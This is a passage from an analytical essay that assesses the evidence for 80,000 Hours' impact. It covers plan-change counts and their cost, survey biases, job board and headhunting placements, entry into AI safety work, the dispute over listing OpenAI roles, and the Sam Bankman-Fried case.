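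The number also measures how many people report a possible influence, rather than how many careers 80,000 Hours changed. If the 604 cases met the 30% threshold, the expected number of changes 80,000 Hours caused is between about 180 and 604. The organisation had spent roughly $19M by the end of 2022, which is $31,000 for each tracked case, or up to about $104,000 for each change it caused. With the estimate of 2,000 cases, the range is $9,400 to $31,000. These figures slightly overstate the cost, because much of the spending in 2022 would have led to career changes later. 80,000 Hours valued an average plan change at hundreds of thousands of dollars. If one accepts that valuation, the work looks worthwhile at any of these costs, but the valuation is by far the least certain number in the calculation.

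### Why a longer newsletter list can raise the count

Subscribers are more likely than other users to complete the impact survey, and 80,000 Hours found that appeals to complete it worked much less well on the podcast than in the newsletter.

This means the count can rise when the list grows, even if the number of career changes stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people change careers, and half of the subscribers among them report it but only a tenth of the others do. If 400 of the 1,000 subscribe, 80,000 Hours hears about 260 changes. If 600 subscribe, it hears about 340, an increase of 31% with no extra impact. These numbers are invented, but the list grew by more than half between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022. The larger count would be closer to the truth, so the bias distorts comparisons between years more than it distorts the total.

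The 2022 survey had other weaknesses. 80,000 Hours invited anyone who had ever interacted with it to take part, so the respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample of users. Every question was optional. A coding error also hid 14 key questions from a large group of respondents, and staff had to follow up by email.

It's also unclear how far the newsletter can change careers without personal contact. In an early survey, 80,000 Hours (2014) found that about a third of reported plan changes resulted from online content alone. But by 2018, it wrote that almost none of the most valuable changes had happened without personal contact with its team or the wider movement. The newsletter could still start the process, but subscriber counts don't show how many readers go on to have that contact.

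80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have published a new total of plan changes since the 604. The summary of its 2021–22 review (80,000 Hours, 2023) already led with growth in listening time, clicks and calls, and a Forum reader asked for more prominent figures on what users had done. The review of 2023 to mid-2025 has a section on organisation-wide metrics but none on plan changes, and in its summary 80,000 Hours reported growth in headcount and engagement hours. Because plan changes usually lag by one to four years, most of those caused by the advertising of 2022 to 2024 would fall after the last public count.

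### Disputes over the evidence

Disputes over headline numbers began soon after the organisation was founded. In 2013 a post on the discussion site LessWrong criticised the Centre for Effective Altruism, which then housed both 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. The critic doubted that 291 members of Giving What We Can would donate the £73M they had pledged, since this seemed to imply average earnings of about £100,000 a year. MacAskill replied that some members gave far more than the usual share of their income, that a pledge is a promise rather than a forecast, and that nobody had presented the total as a measure of impact. He linked to several pages as evidence that a dollar spent on 80,000 Hours did more than a dollar's worth of good, and invited readers to email him for the calculations.

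Ten years later, Forum readers asked for similar evidence during the 2023 fundraising round. Staff kept most of the data private, but said further growth was well above the cost-effectiveness bar for comparable work. For historical cost-effectiveness, they pointed to the 2019 review, then four years old. Large donors have had better access. In 2018, 80,000 Hours offered more detail on costs and plan changes to anyone considering a gift of over $100,000, and it later delayed the 2019 review until it had heard from some of its largest donors (80,000 Hours, 2020). The organisation could publish the spread of its ratings, or the results of a repeat of Cotra's check, without compromising privacy.

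Another objection is that plan changes may be the wrong thing to measure. Nuño Sempere, in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), quoted 80,000 Hours' own view that plan changes capture "only a minority of the value". Todd had thought it plausible that most of the impact came from spreading ideas, especially by turning the effective altruism movement towards the long-run future. Sempere compared the focus on plan changes to looking for lost keys only under the streetlight. He agreed that the career changes seemed valuable, but was unsure about the value of expanding. He also warned that extrapolating from one part of an organisation's impact to the whole leads to large errors. The unmeasured effects could just as well be harmful, so they don't automatically strengthen the case for 80,000 Hours.

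In 2024 a researcher who had interviewed donors for a critical report argued that the DIPY depends mainly on how much good the raters think a given field does. Someone who doubts the case for working on AI risk could rate the same career change at zero or below. The founder of the evaluation system at another career service replied that such ratings still help an organisation make its own decisions, even if outsiders reject them. Both points are fair, but donors can use the ratings only once they have decided whether they share the organisation's priorities.

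One interviewed donor, among the largest supporters of 80,000 Hours from 2014 to 2018, explained why he no longer gave. He accepted that it had enormous influence but doubted that the influence was good, and described two invented people who resembled some he had met. "Alice" donated to effective charities until 80,000 Hours convinced her that her career mattered more. She stopped donating but couldn't get any of the jobs it recommended. "Bob" left valuable work in another field for an AI job that suited him less.

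A count of plan changes would probably miss Alice and could include Bob as a success. 80,000 Hours does look for harm, and by 2018 it had recorded five negative cases and 2,140 positive ones. It has since disclosed another negative case. Before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research, and the advisee published work that they later regretted. But people whom the advice harmed or put off have less reason to answer a survey, so five is likely to be a serious undercount.

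The same donor reported that some funders who care most about AI risk were also sceptical, because they thought 80,000 Hours had sent people to companies that were making AI more powerful. On that view, some of its most impressive plan changes should count as harmful. Koehler replied that it was reasonable to disagree with 80,000 Hours about this and about how highly it ranks AI. She said the organisation was following its best guess after talking to people in the field, and that she worried a lot that it could be wrong about jobs at AI companies.

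## How to judge the counts of jobs filled and people entering AI safety

A filled job is easier to confirm than a change of plans, because the employer knows who it hired and can often say how that person heard of the vacancy. 80,000 Hours counts these filled jobs as "placements". Its last public total of plan changes only runs to the end of 2022, so placements are now its main public evidence of what users went on to do.

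### Placements from the job board

By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a position through its job board in 2024, and another 40 who had done so in 2025. These positions include fellowships, scholarships, grants and volunteer projects as well as jobs, so a few months on a training programme count the same as a permanent post. The board recorded 961,519 clicks on vacancies in 2024, or about 6,800 for each known placement that year.

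80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times higher, or about 430 for 2024. Hiring takes months, so it hears about placements late. It never hears about some of them, because a person who finds a vacancy on the board and applies through the employer's website may not mention the board, and the employer may not ask. Both reasons are sound, but 80,000 Hours hasn't shown how it arrived at a factor of three.

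In early 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that it had learned of about 181 more placements from a later survey of 91 organisations. Some of these people may have started work in 2024 or earlier, so comparing 181 with 142 doesn't show that the board placed more people in 2025. Tripling the enlarged total would also be a mistake, since the survey presumably found some of the placements that the factor of three was meant to cover.

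Only 45 of the organisations gave usable answers about the quality of applicants. At those organisations, about 20.8% of top candidates came from the job board. This is probably the most useful figure 80,000 Hours has published about the board, because it concerns people whom employers seriously wanted, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how staff averaged the answers. If one employer had five top candidates, all from the board, and another had 95, none from the board, the average of the two employers' shares would be 50%, even though the board supplied only 5% of the candidates. Employers who value the board may also have been more willing to give a careful answer.

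The same survey found that the board was sending more weak applicants than in 2024. Median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10, so most employers apparently thought the extra sifting was worth it.

### Would someone else have taken the job?

The board lists vacancies that employers have already advertised publicly, so some of the people who found a job there would have found it anyway. When they wouldn't have, the employer would usually have hired someone else. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, wrote in a Forum comment collected in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies* that organisations may lack the management capacity to absorb more people, even in a field that needs them. If a team has room for only one more researcher, a placement affects who gets the job but not how many researchers the team has.

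As an invented example, suppose that 40 of 100 people placed would never have applied without the job board. For 30 of them, the employer would otherwise have hired a runner-up who is 80% as good, and the other 10 posts would have stayed empty. The employers gain the work of 16 people (30 × 0.2 + 10 × 1), 10 of them in posts that would have stayed empty. A full calculation would also subtract what the 40 would have achieved in other jobs and add what the 30 runners-up went on to do. So 80,000 Hours would learn more by asking employers how often they would have left a post unfilled than by finding another hundred placements.

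### One search in twenty

Headhunting gives somewhat better evidence, because staff know whom they recommended. From 2023 to its review in mid-2025, 80,000 Hours carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches.

The rate is low partly because many of the searches were recent. 80,000 Hours ran 98 searches in 2023 and 129 in 2024, so more than half of the 491 took place in 2025, and many of those employers were probably still hiring when it published the count. If all 24 placements came from the 227 earlier searches, the rate for those searches would be about one in nine.

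80,000 Hours also applies a stricter test, which counts a case only if the employer wasn't already considering the candidate and the candidate hadn't applied by another route. The review reports 15 such cases. The test rules out the most obvious way the same person could have got the same job, and there is no comparable test for the job board. But the test can't show that the post would have stayed empty, since the employer might have hired another applicant. The review nevertheless describes these as roles that "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". The evidence supports only the more modest claim that 80,000 Hours makes on its donation page about 14 cases from 2024, which is that the person who took the role likely wouldn't otherwise have done so.

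The donation page also lists 165 headhunts for 2024, while the review lists 129 searches, possibly because some searches covered several roles. The share of that year's searches that led to a placement passing the stricter test is 8% if the total was 165, or 11% if it was 129.

The service may still be a good use of money despite its low success rate. A search used to take staff two to five hours. At that rate, the 129 searches took 258 to 645 hours, or 18 to 46 hours for each of the 14 placements. This leaves out the work of building the database and finding employers, but even several times as many hours would be worthwhile if a few of the hires were much better than the alternatives.

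Between the start of 2025 and August 2026, 80,000 Hours helped to place more than 40 people, and it ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in the latest quarter. "Helped to place" sounds looser than the stricter test, and readers can't tell from the job advertisement containing these figures how many of the 40 would pass it. Searches from different years also aren't equivalent. In 2025, automation cut the human work in some searches to five minutes, but later that year staff moved back towards fewer searches with more human judgement.

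80,000 Hours also counts "strong new leads", meaning people a hiring manager had not known of before and then contacted. It recorded 647 in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all of the roughly 40 placements had come from these leads, only about 6% of the leads would have been placed.

### How many people enter AI safety?

80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have published any total for the people it has brought into AI safety. It gives donors who ask about this a list of its 2024 activities, including about 240,000 clicks on AI safety and policy vacancies, 14 podcast episodes on AI, and advising calls with "many people" who were excited about working on AI. The page with this list also names some places where people have found jobs through its job board, including the research groups GovAI, Redwood and METR.

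Its example of a person is Neel Nanda, known for research at Google DeepMind on how neural networks work internally. The review adds Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, to its published stories of plan changes. If 80,000 Hours made a real difference to either career, that could be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements. But an organisation that has reached millions of people will have reached some future leaders of the field even if it had no effect on their careers. Success stories also can't show how many others were in the same position and dropped out.

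Credit is hard to divide even in a single case, such as Adam Gleave's. Gleave left a job after ten months because it didn't address the problems he thought most important. He decided to work on AI himself instead of only donating, and after conversations with 80,000 Hours he enrolled in a doctoral programme at Berkeley. The conversations may have changed his mind or only helped with a decision he was about to make.

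80,000 Hours (2026) says that only "a few thousand people" work on the largest risks from AI, but doesn't define who counts. If the field has roughly 3,000 people, the 142 known placements of 2024 would be about 5% of it. Most of those placements were probably not in AI safety, because the board then covered many causes and AI roles received only a quarter of its clicks. If AI's share of placements matched its share of clicks, about 36 people found AI positions, or 1% of the field. Multiplying by three gives about 107 people, or nearly 4%. That would be a substantial contribution for one job board in one year, but some of these people were surely moving between AI safety organisations and didn't enlarge the field. The estimate also leaves out anyone who entered the field through an article, a podcast or an advising call and didn't find their job through the board.

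The board has since become much more focused on AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager reports that 88% of users since the 2025 change of strategy have clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI. This figure isn't comparable with the quarter of clicks in 2024, because it counts users rather than clicks, and "relevant" may cover more roles. The board had also begun to display AI roles more prominently, which would have raised the figure even if users' interests had stayed the same.

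In July 2026 the job board stopped listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It still lists junior ones, mainly in the hope that people will gain skills they later use in AI. A placement at an animal charity therefore still counts, although 80,000 Hours expects much of its value to depend on the person eventually moving to another field.

Job seekers don't always realise that the job board mixes jobs that do good now with jobs that build skills for later. In a Twitter poll with 140 votes, 55% of respondents hadn't known this and thought it mattered. The Forum user who ran the poll wrote in September 2023 that changes to the board had mostly fixed the problem, but added in August 2026 that the board looked misleading again. The voters weren't a random sample of job seekers, but the confusion seems understandable on a site that promises to help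 people have an impact.

### Surveys of people already in the field

80,000 Hours also cites surveys of people who already work on the problems it cares about, or who belong to the effective altruism movement.

| Survey | What respondents did | Result for 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2020 | Wrote freely about what had increased their impact | Tied for most mentioned |
| Coefficient Giving, 2020 | Named the top four of these influences | Fourth most mentioned |
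| Coefficient Giving, 2020 | Rated the influence of items on a list | Second most influential |
| EA Survey, 2024 | Ticked what had been important for getting involved in EA | 59%, the most common answer |
| EA Survey, 2024 | Ticked what had most increased their ability to have an impact | 34%, second to personal contacts |

The first survey covered a selection of people who were doing or interested in longtermist work (Rose, 2021, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*). It was unusually thorough and probably took the typical respondent about three hours. The rankings in the table are weighted by Coefficient Giving's own assessment of how valuable each respondent's career was. 80,000 Hours gives the unweighted rankings in a footnote.

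An unweighted ranking counts every respondent equally. In a weighted ranking, one person whose career the grantmaker values at 50 counts for more than forty people whose careers it values at 1 each. The weighted ranking may be closer to what a donor wants to know, but a donor should prefer it only if they trust the grantmaker's opinion of those careers.

Coefficient Giving, which ran the survey, also provides most of 80,000 Hours' money. Claire Zabel managed the survey and led Coefficient Giving's grantmaking in this area, according to *Introduction & Takeaways*, and leaders of several organisations in the survey, including 80,000 Hours, gave feedback on its design. These ties don't make the answers false, since Coefficient Giving needed accurate ones to decide whom to fund, and the people who run an advice service know which questions would make sense to its users. But a small donor shouldn't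 treat a good survey result and a large grant as two independent endorsements.

Coefficient Giving ran a larger survey in 2023 but has not released a public version. 80,000 Hours says it was told that it had positively influenced the careers of a similar proportion of respondents in 2020–2022. Outsiders can't check that, or see what the survey found about 80,000 Hours' negative effects.

The EA Survey comes from a different organisation, Rethink Priorities, and gives outsiders more information about its possible biases. 80,000 Hours had referred 18.5% of the 2024 respondents. Excluding them lowers the share who called 80,000 Hours important for getting involved from 59% to 53%, which is still the highest for any factor. Respondents could tick several factors, and those who ticked any chose 3.7 on average, so the survey allows the same double counting as the plan-change scores. The 34% combines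 the website, podcast, job board and advising, and excludes respondents who ticked nothing.

A survey of members can show how many of them used 80,000 Hours, but not what share of its users joined. Like the plan-change surveys, it also mostly misses people who were put off. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* did ask about negative influences on people's involvement, and 80,000 Hours came second there too, with 9.6%, behind personal contacts with 13.2%. Rethink Priorities thought this was probably because more people had come across these two than other influences. That is plausible, but wider exposure must also explain some of their success in the list of positive influences.

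80,000 Hours' own 2022 user survey had a stronger bias of this kind, because the organisation sent it to people whose plan changes were already on record. Team leaders also wrote personally to people their programmes had affected.

### The dispute over jobs at OpenAI

Using any of these counts as evidence of impact assumes that getting someone into a job is good. In 2024 a Forum user challenged that assumption and asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the job board. The user wrote that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, but provided nothing close to that and then disbanded the team. The user added that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, so outsiders could infer little from their silence.

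Barnes agreed with much of this and had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise safety. But he said the job board recommended particular roles, not employers, and he had already limited the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that it is better if nobody steals a company's models, even if the company is reckless.

The critic's harder question was how 80,000 Hours would notice if OpenAI called research "alignment" when it mainly improved its products. Barnes largely relied on the teams' descriptions of their work. He said he would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year, or that changed its stated goal. That is a fair test, but someone who took a job on the job board's recommendation could be a year into it before the team failed the test.

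Another commenter doubted that the listings helped even if the jobs were good. They argued that OpenAI is so well known that anyone able to do important safety work there would hardly need a job board to find it. The listing would mostly sway undecided people, by suggesting that 80,000 Hours approved. If so, placements at famous AI companies are among the least likely to have depended on the job board and the most likely to do harm. I expect the first claim to hold more often than the second, since a security engineer who applies because of the board may still do useful work.

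80,000 Hours changed the notes on its OpenAI listings after the discussion. The critic said the new wording was better but still insufficient. In its current policy, 80,000 Hours says that listing a role doesn't mean it approves of the employer's mission. It advises that it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm, even "for the greater good". A harmless or useful role at a harmful organisation can be worth taking if it is significantly better than the person's other options, though working there may change their values.

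This policy depends on judging each role separately, but staff normally spend less than a minute on the details when the employer and type of role are familiar. That is long enough to check the job title and the team, but not to find out whether the team's work makes AI safer. 80,000 Hours could learn more by asking the people it has placed at AI companies what they were working on two years after they were placed.

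### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sometimes two years isn't long enough. On an early page of career-change stories, 80,000 Hours listed Sam Bankman-Fried, who had just accepted a job at a trading firm, among the people who had switched to "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). The organisation had tracked about $150,000 in donations from the group, expected much more, and said the stories helped to estimate "a lower bound on our impact".

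For years Sam Bankman-Fried looked like an outstanding success. He became a billionaire and a large donor, and 80,000 Hours presented him as a positive example on its website and interviewed him on its podcast. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. 80,000 Hours now says that featuring him so prominently was a mistake it deeply regrets. It has removed most references to him and changed how it vets such stories.

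Donations already made are a lower bound on the group's impact only if nobody in it goes on to do serious harm. If harm is as concentrated as the benefits were in the old plan-change scores, the harm one person does can outweigh the good done by everyone else in the count.

80,000 Hours' share of the blame for the harm he caused depends on what he would have done without it, as does its share of the credit for his donations. An evaluator who gave it 30% of the credit for his career should also give it 30% of the blame, unless the advice affected his choice to donate but not his choice of work. His case is extreme, so it is weak evidence of how often career changes turn out badly. But the bankruptcy and trial at least made the harm clear. A researcher who joins an AI company may make its systems safer or help it build dangerous ones sooner, and there may never be clear evidence of which happened.
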